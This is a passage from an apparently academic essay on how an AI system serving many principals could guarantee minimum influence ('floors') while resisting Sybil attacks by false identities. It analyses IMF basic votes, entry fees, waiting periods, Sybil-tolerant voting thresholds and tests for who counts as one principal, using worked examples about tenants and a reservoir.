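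The bound also depends on how one measures power. The Banzhaf index counts how often a party is critical across all possible groups, regardless of the order in which parties join. Gafni and colleagues describe one player with 3,200 votes facing 64,000 players with one vote each. The large player has less than 5% of the votes, but if half of all votes are enough to pass a proposal, it has almost all the power by this index. The small players' votes tend to divide almost evenly, so the large player nearly always decides the result.

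It isn't obvious that any of this affects an AI system. Gafni and colleagues point out that accounts with one owner will probably vote together, so splitting doesn't change which proposals pass. Splitting matters when somebody pays for each account's consent, or when the system divides benefits according to the power index. A system that adds up weighted utilities doesn't reward splitting in either of these ways. If its designers also want to require a threshold of consent for drastic actions, they should avoid letting accounts bargain separately over their consent, especially when the threshold is close to unanimity.

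### People with nothing invested

The main objection to stake-based floors is that they guarantee influence in proportion to property, so those who already own the most get the most, as with token votes. In the block of flats with a floor of 0.1, the company paid for nine tenths of the equipment and gets 0.09. If the tenants paid for the rest equally, they each get 0.001. A tenant who contributed nothing would get nothing, although the system controls her heating as much as anyone else's.

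Supporters can reply that investors also need protection. The company might refuse to pay for equipment if a few wrong predictions could leave it with no say in how the system used that equipment. A stake-based floor gives it some assurance, and a small investor gets the same protection for each dollar as a large one. But this argument only supports protecting investors and gives no reason to leave everyone else without a minimum.

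A more ambitious reply is that people have more than money at risk. A tenant who could lose her heating in winter has a stake in the system's decisions even if she never paid for a boiler. Counting exposure to harm as stake could give people without property a substantial floor.

It is difficult to decide how to add up exposure. If the system measures possible losses in money, a tenant with belongings worth $50,000 counts ten times as much as one with belongings worth $5,000, and the objection about wealth applies again. If it measures danger to life and health, most people in the building have roughly the same exposure. Someone whose medical equipment needs electricity might count for more, but each person has only one life to protect, so the measure is close to a count of persons.

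Such a measure also loses the resistance to splitting that made stake attractive. When someone divides $100 between two accounts, each account has $50. But if she reports her exposure under both accounts, she can truthfully state in each that a heating failure would endanger her life. The system can't divide the exposure between the accounts unless it can link them to the same person.

Suppose half of the 0.1 floor is allocated in proportion to money and half in proportion to exposure, and all ten tenants are equally exposed. Each tenant gets 0.005 from the exposure half. If one of them registers nine more accounts and claims the same exposure under each, he gets 10/19 of that half, or 0.026, and the others drop to 0.0026 each. The exposure half becomes a fixed-pool floor divided among accounts, and stopping the attack would require proof of personhood, which allocating by stake was supposed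 to make unnecessary.

Exposure can sometimes be tied to something other than a person. The building has a known number of flats, and a tenant with ten accounts still lives in only one. The system could divide the exposure half equally among occupied flats and let each household share its portion. It would need a reliable list of tenancies, and a family of five would get the same floor as someone living alone. The landlord would also have a reason to report empty flats as occupied. Dividing by flat may be acceptable for heating, flooding or noise, where harm depends on where people live. A system that gives medical advice across a whole country has no comparable list of places, so equal protection from its mistakes would require a register of people.

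## The view that identities can stay unverified if floors are capped, priced or delayed

A register of people is expensive to build, requires documents or biometrics, and leaves out some of the people who most need a floor. A designer could instead let anyone register, accept that some accounts will be false, and limit what those accounts can win. Bennett and colleagues divide the defences for token votes in the same way, into those that tie accounts to people and those that let anyone open more accounts but add other safeguards.

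Verification doesn't remove the need for such limits either. It makes a second identity more expensive, but as Bennett and colleagues note, it stops an attacker only if credentials cost more than the attacker expects to gain from them. On this view, a verified register differs from an open one mainly in the price of a false identity. How much each kind of limit burdens honest principals still has to be worked out.

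### A ceiling on all guaranteed weight

A fixed-pool floor limits a splitter's gain because the total guaranteed weight never grows. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has had such a floor since 2011. Most of a member's votes depend on its quota, the sum it subscribes to the fund, but every member also has some basic votes regardless of its quota.

Under the old rule, each member had 250 basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota. The amended text, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, instead divides 5.502% of all votes equally among the members. That figure is still current, since the only later amendment, in force since January 2016, reformed the Executive Board. The IMF now lists 191 members, so each is guaranteed about 0.029% of the votes.

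The old floor had shrunk without anyone attacking it. The IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* list founding quotas for 44 countries, totalling $8.8 billion. With one vote per $100,000 of quota, basic votes would have made up 11% of the total if all 44 had joined. Quotas then grew while each member's 250 basic votes stayed the same. At 2017 quotas, basic votes would have made up about 1% of the total under the old rule. One aim of the amendment the IMF proposed in 2008 was to keep basic votes a constant share of all votes.

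The pool supplies a large share of small members' votes. In the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), the United States has 831,406 votes, or 16.53% of the total, while Armenia has 2,752 and Montenegro 2,069. These figures imply about 1,460 basic votes per member, which is more than half of Armenia's votes and about 70% of Montenegro's.

By the same arithmetic, if the United States had joined as fifty separate states, its share would have risen from 16.5% to 17.7%, and Armenia would have lost about 11% of its votes. Even with an unlimited number of states, the United States' share could not have passed 22%. The old rule had no such ceiling. Under it, ten thousand invented members with 250 votes each would have held about a third of all votes, compared with 5.4% under the pool.

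The ceiling protects honest principals from splitters by keeping everyone's guarantee small. If the ten-principal example used a pool of 0.055 instead of 0.2, the splitter could never pass 0.15, but each floor would start at 0.0055 instead of 0.02.

Where decisions need a threshold of votes, a small floor can give its holder no influence. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, which once had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Union. A decision needed 12 votes, and the other five members had two or four each, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

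Large principals also have reasons to keep the pool small. Changing IMF quotas requires 85% of the votes, so the United States, which holds more than 15%, can block a change alone. Under the 2017 quotas, a pool of 15% would have reduced its share to just under 15% and ended that veto. The International Finance Corporation, an arm of the World Bank that invests in private companies, has a pool almost the same size as the IMF's. Its basic votes make up 5.55% of the total, according to the World Bank.

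### Named seats for the founders

Invented members are little threat to the IMF because it controls who joins. Its founding members were the countries at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference that accepted membership before the end of 1945. The Board of Governors decides when and on what terms other countries may join. An AI system could likewise give its founding principals named seats and admit newcomers only with their consent. Such a closed list requires no iris scans, and Ju and colleagues proved that a floor on it is safe from transfers of stake.

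But the dispute is then over whom to admit. Under a fixed pool, an eleventh principal reduces each existing floor from 0.020 to 0.018, so the founders have a small reason to refuse any newcomer. The IMF requires the terms for new members to follow principles consistent with those applied to existing members, which protects a country from joining on worse terms but not from being kept waiting.

Founders can also admit too many principals. Suppose admission takes a simple majority, and six of the ten founders agree to let in one another's subsidiaries. After 51 admissions, the six control 57 of 61 seats, and their combined weight has risen from 0.60 to just over two thirds. In the cake example, that is enough to get the whole cake. Requiring eight of the ten to agree would prevent this, but any three could then block a newcomer who badly needed a floor.

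Founders may also split for honest reasons. Yugoslavia was on the IMF's founding list, and by 2017 Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Macedonia and Montenegro were separate members, each with its own basic votes. This was not a Sybil attack, but an admissions committee for an AI system would have to distinguish such a split from a company's reorganisation, which lawyers can make look much the same.

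### The entry fee that stops splitting

Charging for each identity avoids having to judge applicants. Suppose an identity with stake s gets φ + βs votes, where φ is the floor and β is the number of votes per unit of stake. The system then scales all the votes to sum to 1. A principal has S to spend, and each identity costs a fee of e, which leaves less for stake. With k identities, the principal has

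kφ + β(S − ke) = βS + k(φ − βe) votes.

Each extra identity adds φ votes but costs a fee that would have bought βe votes as stake. Splitting therefore gains a principal votes unless βe is at least φ. Scaling doesn't change this condition, because a principal's share of the total always rises with its own votes.

At the lowest fee that meets the condition, φ − βe is zero, so the principal has βS votes whatever k is. An honest newcomer with one identity therefore gets the same number of votes as her money would have bought without a floor, and the guarantee no longer subsidises her. A higher fee would leave her with less than her proportional share, and a person with less than e to spend can't enter.

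Under the IMF's old rule, φ was 250 votes. A quota of 25 million special drawing rights carried that many votes, so the deterrent fee would have been 25 million special drawing rights. A fee of 25 million dollars would have exceeded the entire founding quota of 19 of the 44 countries. Panama and Liberia, with quotas of half a million dollars each, would have had to pay fifty times their quotas to join.

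Returning the fees doesn't solve this. If the system divides them equally among identities, each identity gets back what it paid, so splitting is free again. If it divides them in proportion to stake, the fees still deter splitting, but they transfer money from the poorest principals to the richest.

A refundable deposit has to be just as large if stake is also money that a principal locks up, even though a deposit seems gentler. It deters principals from splitting into several accounts only because they could have used the same money as stake to get votes. Bennett and colleagues add that confiscating the deposits of false accounts brings back identity checks, because someone has to judge which accounts are false.

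### How large a floor an identity's cost can support

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna include such costs in a more general model, in which every player can buy extra identities. They point out that conventional mechanism design implicitly treats a second identity as infinitely expensive, while most work on false names treats it as free. Studies of Sybil attacks also usually assume that only one attacker can use several identities and that everyone else is honest.

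One of their remedies is to shrink the total reward as more players appear. When identities are free, a minimum that depends only on their number has to fall by at least half with each new one, as the earlier calculation for a default objective showed. Extending that calculation to identities that cost c gives a gentler decline:

minimum with n identities = c + (R − c)/2ⁿ⁻¹,

where R is the minimum for a lone identity. If R is 0.2 and an identity costs the equivalent of 0.005 of weight, ten identities can each have about 0.0054, compared with 0.0004 if identities are free. But 0.005 of that only repays the cost of registering, so the entry fee's drawback returns in a different setting.

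*Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* reaches a similar limit in markets. The paper studies prices that rise faster than the quantity bought, as in many water tariffs, so that everyone can afford a little. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets the curve, and ρ = 1 is an ordinary flat price. If the value of a purchase grows in proportion to its size, a buyer whose purchase is worth v pays ρv and keeps a gain of (1 − ρ)v. A second account would repeat that gain at the cost of one more identity, κ. Splitting therefore doesn't pay as long as

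v(1 − ρ) ≤ κ.

For example, if the largest buyer's purchase is worth 100 and an identity costs 5, ρ must be at least 0.95. The price is then almost flat, so whoever values the good most can buy nearly everything.

No other pricing rule avoids the problem in general. Suppose one buyer values each unit of a good at w, which is more than 1, and everyone else values it at 1. The others will buy an amount x at price p only if p is at most x. The keen buyer could also buy x through each new account she opens, paying p + κ each time, where κ is the cost of an identity. She will do so without limit unless wx is at most p + κ. Both conditions hold only if x is at most κ/(w − 1). If w is 5 and an identity costs 0.01, none of the other buyers can get more than 0.0025 units.

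The theorem is about goods for sale, but its logic applies to a floor that principals pay for. A price alone can't distinguish a principal who values influence only slightly from one who values it more, because if a minimum is cheap enough for the first, the second will want to buy it many times.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also point out that a mechanism that discourages splitting may stop doing so if a player can commit its identities to a strategy in advance. One of their examples is Cournot competition, where sellers choose how much to produce. If the price is 1 minus total output and production is free, two sellers earn 1/9 each. Suppose one of them registers as two sellers and binds both, perhaps through a program on a blockchain, to compete as if they had separate owners. Each of the three sellers then earns 1/16, so the splitter earns 1/8 in total, up from 1/9. The gain comes at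 the rival's expense, because the rival cuts output when it faces two committed competitors.

### Floors that grow with time

A system could make newcomers wait instead of pay. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) analyses this arrangement in online communities where anyone can drop a bad name and return under a new one. Established members then have reason to distrust all newcomers, who have to earn better treatment by behaving well for a while. This discourages people from abandoning a name, because they would have to earn that treatment again under the next one. It does less to stop someone who keeps several names at once and builds up trust in all of them.

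Suppose each identity's floor in the ten-principal example grows steadily from zero to full size over a year, and the pool is divided in proportion to how far each identity has matured. If the splitter opens ten more accounts in January, it gains nothing that day. By July, each new account counts as half an identity and the splitter's weight is 0.16. By the following January, its weight reaches 0.19, which it would have reached immediately without the delay, so the attacker only has to start a year early.

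Delay therefore works best against attacks that were not planned far in advance. If the system announces a decision a month ahead, an account opened in response counts for only a twelfth of a full identity by then. Bennett and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rules that give older tokens more votes or check balances at an earlier date. They warn that someone preparing a major attack can fund the accounts months in advance. Such a person could also stockpile mature accounts and sell them.

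Honest people may lose more from waiting than attackers do. If a floor grows evenly from zero to full over the first year, a tenant who stays for two years has an average of three quarters of a full floor, while a company that keeps its false accounts for ten years averages 95%. A tenant who moves in during October has only a quarter of her floor in January, when she most needs the heating.

The waiting period is more useful if someone checks for false accounts during it. If monthly checks caught a tenth of the remaining false accounts, 28% would survive a year. But if the same checks wrongly removed 1% of honest newcomers each month, about 11% of them would be gone by the time their floors matured. These rates are invented to show how small monthly errors add up.

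### Voting rules that tolerate false accounts

Some decisions concern the floor itself, such as how large the pool should be or whether to admit a newcomer. For votes of this kind, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that some voters are false and make it harder to change the status quo. They aim for two properties:

- Safety means that false voters can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine ones.
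- Liveness means that the genuine voters can change the status quo even if the false ones object.

Let σ be the false share of all voters. In the worst case for safety, every false voter supports a change. A majority of genuine voters supports it too only if the total in favour exceeds

σ + ½(1 − σ) = ½ + σ/2.

The rule therefore requires a change to win more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the votes, where σ is the false voters' share of the total. The worst case for liveness is that every false voter opposes the change. The genuine voters, who make up the remaining 1 − σ, can then reach the threshold only if σ is below one third.

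Suppose eight tenants and two false accounts vote on enlarging the pool. With σ = 0.2, the change needs more than six of the ten votes. If both false accounts support it, it still needs the votes of five tenants, a majority of the eight. If both oppose it, it needs seven tenants. The table gives the requirements for larger votes.

| False share of voters | Votes needed for a change | Genuine support needed if all false voters object |
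|---|---|---|
| None | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 93% |
| One third | More than 67% | Impossible |

No rule could exceed the one-third limit, because a rule has only the ballots to go on. Suppose a third of the voters are false, and two thirds of all ballots favour a change. If those ballots came from all the genuine voters, liveness requires the change to pass. If they came from the false voters and half of the genuine ones, the change lacks a genuine majority, and safety requires it to fail.

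Abstention makes the limit stricter. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, restore safety by adding imaginary votes for the status quo. Let μ be the share of the register made up of genuine voters who stay at home. They prove that a rule can have both properties only if

3σ + 2μ < 1.

For example, a register of 100 might contain 10 false voters, 20 genuine people who abstain and 70 who vote. The rule adds 30 votes for the status quo to the 80 ballots cast, so a change needs 56 of the 110 votes. If all the false voters support the change, it needs 46 genuine votes, which is a majority of all 90 genuine people. If they all oppose it, it needs the votes of 56 of the 70 genuine voters.

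If abstainers are a random sample of the genuine voters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. Even that may be too strict for many online votes. Meir and colleagues mention a budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people voted. If 92.5% of a register abstained at random, the rule could tolerate less than 2.5% false voters.

Imaginary votes also work for settings on a scale. Suppose nine tenants want the heating at 16, 17 and so on up to 24 degrees, and the system takes the median, which is 20. Two false accounts asking for 24 would raise it to 21. If the current setting is 18, adding two imaginary votes for 18 brings the result back to 20. If the false accounts ask for 16 instead, the heating stays at 18. The false accounts can keep the temperature where it is, but they can't move it past the tenants' median or further away from it.

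All of this requires an estimate of σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of voters and adding a margin of safety, which is much less intrusive than checking everyone. If an inspector finds 10 false accounts in a sample of 100, σ could plausibly be 16%, and a cautious designer would set the threshold at 58%. But an inspection may miss recruited people, because they are real. The 23 operators who controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts could have blocked every change under this rule.

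An attacker can also push σ past the limit by registering half as many false accounts as genuine ones. On a register of a million honest people, that costs about $140,000 at 28 cents per account. Tolerance therefore requires another barrier to limit the number of false accounts.

Its drawback for honest principals is that change becomes difficult, which is hardest on people the present arrangement treats badly. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that voters should always have the option of keeping things as they are. Otherwise, whoever draws up the list of options can rule out the status quo in advance. In an example they take from earlier work, a proposal wins with four of nine first-choice votes although five of the nine voters would rather have no change. The argument is persuasive for a vote on moving a hospital, but less so for a wheelchair user whose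 building has no ramp, because the status quo already harms her.

Safety also protects only the majority of genuine voters. Ninety genuine people can still outvote ten, so a tolerant voting rule can't replace a floor. It can, however, make a floor harder for false accounts to abolish.

### Requiring stake and persons to agree

Another safeguard is to hold two votes under different rules and adopt a change only if both approve it. The United States can't pass a law without the approval of both the House of Representatives, where seats follow population, and the Senate, where states have equal representation. An AI system could require a majority in one vote weighted by stake and in another that counts each person equally. An attacker would then need money to win the first and people, or many accounts, to win the second.

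As with supermajorities, the protection works much better against an attacker who wants to force a change than against one who wants to block it. If Uniswap required both an ordinary token vote and a quadratic vote, the cheap attack on quadratic voting described earlier could no longer pass a proposal by itself, but it could still block one that everyone else supported.

The arrangement also fails if one principal can win both votes. In the block of flats, the property company paid for nine tenths of the equipment, so it controls the vote by stake. The ten tenants can stop it in the vote by persons, but if that vote counts unverified accounts, the company can outvote them with eleven accounts.

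Bennett and colleagues suggest an identity quorum, under which a proposal also needs the approval of a set number of verified people. Only some participants then have to prove who they are. Suppose four of the ten tenants are willing to be verified, and major changes need the approval of three of them. The company's false accounts don't count towards the quorum, and the other six tenants keep their privacy. But those six must rely on their neighbours to refuse a bad proposal, and the company has to win over only three people to meet the quorum.

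## What a floor is for, and who counts as one principal

A quorum of three verified tenants protects the building only if the three decide independently. If one works for the property company and another gets a rent discount for following the company's instructions, the designer has to decide whether the quorum contains three principals or two. The answer depends partly on the floor's purpose, which differs between views that attach floors to persons, to groups and to stake.

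### Four purposes

A floor might protect people who never chose the system. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) divides an AI system's possible principals into shareholders, who build, deploy, use or profit from it, and stakeholders, whom it affects. Many people are both, and LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the two groups are separate. In one of the paper's examples, a predictive policing model trained on arrest records sends police back to the neighbourhoods where they already make the most arrests, and the residents have the least opportunity to correct it.

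If a floor is meant to secure each person's basic interests, it should go to everyone the system affects, whether or not they invested money or opened an account. Owning three companies doesn't increase a landlord's need for heat, so this purpose supports floors for persons. But in a large system, a guaranteed share of influence protects those interests poorly. If 1,320 people share a pool of 0.3, each gets about 0.00023. Someone with no other weight then prevails against everyone else only if her loss is about 4,400 times their average gain. A rule that no occupied flat may fall below 16 degrees would protect her better, and she would gain nothing by registering twice.

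A floor may instead be meant to keep every party willing to stay. Critch and Russell saw the risk that parties would leave as a weakness of contracts that settle bets. This risk depends on who can leave together. A union that calls out all of a hospital's nurses can close it, while one nurse quitting changes little. The guarantee should therefore go to groups that can act together, and it should give each group at least as good an outcome as leaving would. The core-based floors described earlier do this, and a firm can't raise them by opening more accounts.

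Bob needed a floor because his predictions about the cakes had failed but might later come true. To recover, he needs only a minimum proportional to his starting weight, which stake-based fixed share gives him. The need for recovery supports floors proportional to stake, but it gives no reason to guarantee a minimum to a tenant who never had any weight.

A designer may also want the floor to help the people who are worst off. That purpose supports floors for persons too, but the system then has to find out who has the least.

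### When the rich can look poor

Suppose four tenants own 1 each and their landlord owns 96, and the system divides a pool equally among accounts that own no more than 1. The landlord can split the 96 evenly over 96 accounts, which then collect 96% of the pool. The split also lowers the building's Gini coefficient from 0.76 to 0, which makes wealth look perfectly equal. The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

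Splitting can also make inequality look worse. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who own 10 each. If one of them divides her money into 9 and 1, an observer sees holdings of 10, 9 and 1, with a Gini coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0. Measured inequality is therefore not a reliable lower limit on true inequality.

Yaish and colleagues prove that no inequality measure can be immune to false identities and also satisfy the transfer principle, which says that inequality falls when a richer person gives money to a poorer one and remains at least as rich. Suppose one person owns everything, 1 unit. She could report two accounts with 0.5 each, or one with 0.9 and one with 0.1. Such a measure must give both reports the same score because the true distribution is the same, but the transfer principle requires a higher score for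 the second report.

The only measures that remain Sybil-proof depend on total wealth alone. In the landlord's building, such a measure would give the same score no matter who owned the 100. If the score must also stay the same when people count their money in cents instead of dollars, it has to be the same number for every economy. Yaish and colleagues leave open whether a measure could tolerate a limited number of false identities or give approximately correct answers.

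The theorem concerns measurement, but a floor for the worst off relies on similar information, and verifying persons supplies only part of it. The landlord could register once, declare a personal wealth of 1, and keep the other 95 in shell companies, which Yaish and colleagues describe as an offline counterpart of false accounts. To detect this, the system would have to trace what each verified person owns, but the personhood credentials described earlier are designed to reveal nothing about their holders. Helping the worst off therefore requires more intrusive checks than the other three purposes.

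### Common control, common interest and common ownership

Nag's rule that each identity has one owner is convenient for proofs, but it doesn't cover identities that several people influence. To decide whether several identities count as one principal, a designer could ask whether the same person or body directs them, whether they gain from the same decisions, or whether they have the same owner. These tests give different answers in hard cases.

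| Case | Common control | Common interest | Common ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's independently managed subsidiaries | Not from day to day | Partly | Yes |
| A union whose members vote as instructed | Yes, while they comply | Mostly | No |
| A family sharing one credential | Whoever holds the device decides | Partly | Shared |
| Paid recruits who agree with the cause | Yes, if the payer gives the instructions | Yes | No |

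The subsidiaries may disagree with one another for years, but the parent can replace their managers as soon as it needs their votes. A control test should therefore be based on who has the power to direct an identity, even if they rarely use it. Under a test based only on past behaviour, the subsidiaries would count as independent until the parent directed their votes on a decision it cared about.

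Union members differ from subsidiaries because the union can't replace them. A member's vote is her own, even when it follows the union's advice, if the ballot is secret and she can disobey without penalty. If officials can see her vote and expel her for it, they have some control over it, though the voting record might be identical in both cases.

The family poses the opposite problem, because several people share one identity. Counting them as one principal may be fine if the floor is meant to keep the household in the arrangement. If it is meant to protect each person, a family of four gets a quarter of the protection it should, and a teenager whose parents hold the device may get none.

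If the recruits would give different instructions once the payments stopped, the payer controls their floors. If they would give the same instructions, the payer hasn't changed their opinions but may have led more of them to register. A campaign that pays its supporters' bus fares to a polling station does much the same, and nobody would call those supporters false identities.

American campaign finance law routinely has to settle such cases. It limits how much a political committee can give to a candidate, so a donor with two committees could otherwise give twice as much. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1987) explained that Congress added "anti-proliferation rules" to prevent unions and corporations from setting up large numbers of funds through their locals and subsidiaries. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, applies one shared limit to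 committees that the same person, organisation or group established, financed, maintained or controlled (*Affiliation and contribution limits*). The federal regulation (eCFR) extends this to committees set up by a company's parent or subsidiaries.

Washington State applies a similar rule. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Automatic Affiliation* describes three people who set up a committee, collect money from like-minded donors, and then set up a second committee, hoping to give twice as much. The two committees share one contribution limit because the same people run them. The listed grounds for combining committees don't include agreement alone, so strangers who support the same candidate can keep separate limits.

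The law also handles doubtful cases by assigning the burden of proof. The FEC presumes that a party's state committee directs and controls its local committees unless they can show otherwise. An AI system could treat a subsidiary as part of its parent until the subsidiary proved its independence, perhaps by showing that the parent couldn't dismiss its board. Some independent subsidiaries would lose their floors because they couldn't prove their independence. This approach also requires a known parent, so it doesn't help with anonymous accounts.

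A common-interest test can be applied without knowing who owns which accounts. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, use one to measure how concentrated power is in blockchain organisations. They group voters whose interests align across a set of votes and add up each group's tokens. If someone with 51 of 100 tokens spreads them evenly over 51 accounts, each account holds only 1% of the tokens, but the largest bloc still holds at least 51%. Fábrega and colleagues prove that such splitting leaves their measure unchanged, assuming that all of a person's accounts have the same interests. Nobody can observe interests directly, so in practice they estimate interests from voting records, which a careful splitter can make misleading.

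This test is better suited to studying concentration than to distributing floors. Fábrega and colleagues also put all voters who care very little about any of the votes into one bloc, because apathy leaves decisions to the few who take part. If each bloc received one floor, thousands of unconnected people would share a single floor because none of them had felt strongly about the decisions so far.

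The purpose of a floor helps determine which test to use. Control matters most if the floor is meant to keep parties from leaving, since a body that directs fifty identities can withdraw all fifty. Ownership matters most if the floor is meant to help the worst off, because an account that looks poor may belong to someone rich. If the floor protects each person's basic interests, a recruit should keep her own floor even while someone else directs her, and the system should find another way to learn what she needs.

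Miscounting principals matters more when one of them controls a large share of the identities. Nag proves, for markets where prices respond smoothly to changes in demand, that the gain from coordinating false reports shrinks to zero if every principal's share of the identities approaches zero as the market grows. A principal that keeps a constant share, such as a fifth, may still profit however large the market becomes. If this carries over to floors, a large system can tolerate counting some couples as two principals, but not overlooking someone who controls a fifth of the register.

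### False identities and sincere allies

Suppose ten accounts ask every month for a ramp at the entrance to a building. In one building, the accounts belong to ten residents who need the ramp. In another, all ten belong to a contractor who hopes to be paid for building it. If the requests are the same, a rule that relies only on the system's record of them must grant the same number of influence floors in both cases. Granting ten would reward the contractor for using extra accounts, and granting one would leave nine residents without a floor. Granting three would still give the contractor two extra floors and leave seven residents without one.

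Studies of social media face the same difficulty. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that activists can coordinate openly and sincerely, while someone else can run a single fake account without coordinating. Researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that people can also behave alike without coordinating.

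Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched about 4.5 million tweets, mostly from October to December 2023, for accounts that behaved alike. They compared the accounts' hashtags, links, wording, images and retweets. Keeping only the most similar pairs, about one in 100,000, left 541 accounts in 11 groups. The widely shared misleading claims were concentrated in three of the groups, while the others mainly posted advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The researchers checked what the accounts claimed, not who ran them, so one person might still have run all the accounts in a humanitarian group. Even so, removing all 11 groups as attackers would have silenced a lot of campaigning that may have been sincere.

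A gentler approach is to give similar accounts less weight, as the correlation discount described earlier does. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop such a method for posts in a news feed. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

1. Choose a distance, and link any two posts that are closer to each other than that.
2. Treat linked posts that have exactly the same neighbours as copies, and give each set of copies the same total weight.
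3. Repeat this for every distance up to a limit, and average the results.

They prove a limit on how much visibility an attacker can gain from close variants of a post, however many there are. To gain more, the attacker has to make the variants less alike. In a small simulation, a feed had 26 posts, including six similar ones from independent users. An attacker then added 20 variants of another post. When all posts had equal weight, the variants took up almost half the feed, but the new method cut their share to about that of a few independent posts.

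Like the correlation discount, the method reduced the weight of people who sincerely agreed, in this case the six independent users. Berriaud and colleagues accept this drawback because existing feeds usually reward repetition. The drawback is harder to justify for a floor, since people may repeat a request because the system has ignored it.

Private questions don't reliably distinguish the two buildings either. The system could offer each account a warmer flat in return for giving up the ramp. The contractor would refuse because he wants the contract, and a resident who uses a wheelchair might refuse because she can't get through the front door. To tell the buildings apart, someone has to check whether ten people who need a ramp live there.

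### A company, a town and a federation

The choice of unit can change which party gets its way. Suppose a power company, a town and a farmers' federation share an AI system that manages a reservoir. Stake determines 70% of the total weight, and the other 30% is a pool for floors. The company has 70% of the stake and 20 people, the town has 10% and 1,000 people, and the federation has 20% and 300 people. Nobody belongs to more than one party. The table shows each party's total weight under different ways of dividing the pool.

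| How the system divides the pool | Company | Town | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One floor per registered party | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| The same, but the company registers as 18 parties | 0.76 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| One floor per person | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| In proportion to stake | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose the company wants to drain the reservoir for electricity, the town and the federation want to keep it full, and the payoffs match those in the cake example. The system then drains the reservoir if the company's weight exceeds two thirds, which happens if the pool is allocated by stake or if the company registers as 18 parties. If each person gets one floor, or each party gets one and no party splits, the system compromises on a half-full reservoir.

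Three registrations are enough for the company, rather than 18, because they give it 0.49 + 0.3 × 3/5 = 0.67, just over two thirds. If floors belonged to persons, it would have to control the floors of 758 of the other 1,300 people, by buying their credentials or paying them to follow instructions.

The town could reasonably object to one floor per party, because a floor of 0.10 comes to 0.0001 for each resident and 0.005 for each person at the company. It could also object to dividing the pool by stake, since a flood might destroy homes whose owners never paid for the dam. Giving each person a floor only partly meets these objections, because the rest of the weight still follows stake. Each person at the company therefore has about 83 times as much total influence as a resident.

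The company could object that floors for persons leave it with less than half the weight even though it provided 70% of the stake. It might have refused to invest on those terms, leaving the others with no reservoir to manage. This objection is reasonable if the company could have invested elsewhere, but weaker if this site was the only place it could build. Its 18 registrations would be harder to defend, because they add no money, people or risk.

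The federation could object to giving each person a floor, because the town has more than three times as many people and may outweigh the farmers in every dispute over irrigation. If each party gets one floor instead, the federation could argue that it should have six, because it consists of six local associations with separate members and elected leaders. Six floors would give it a weight of 0.365 and reduce the company's weight to about 0.53 and the town's to about 0.11. Under a control test, the associations have a better claim to separate floors than the company's 18 registrations, provided the federation can't overrule them. But the town could then ask for a floor for each of its neighbourhoods.

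Grouping parties by behaviour would undo the company's split, since its registrations would all make the same requests. But it could also penalise the town and the federation if they kept agreeing about the reservoir, because the system might count them as one party and give them a single floor to share. The company would then have 0.64, the town 0.145 and the federation 0.215. The town and the federation would each have lost 0.025, and the company would have gained 0.05.
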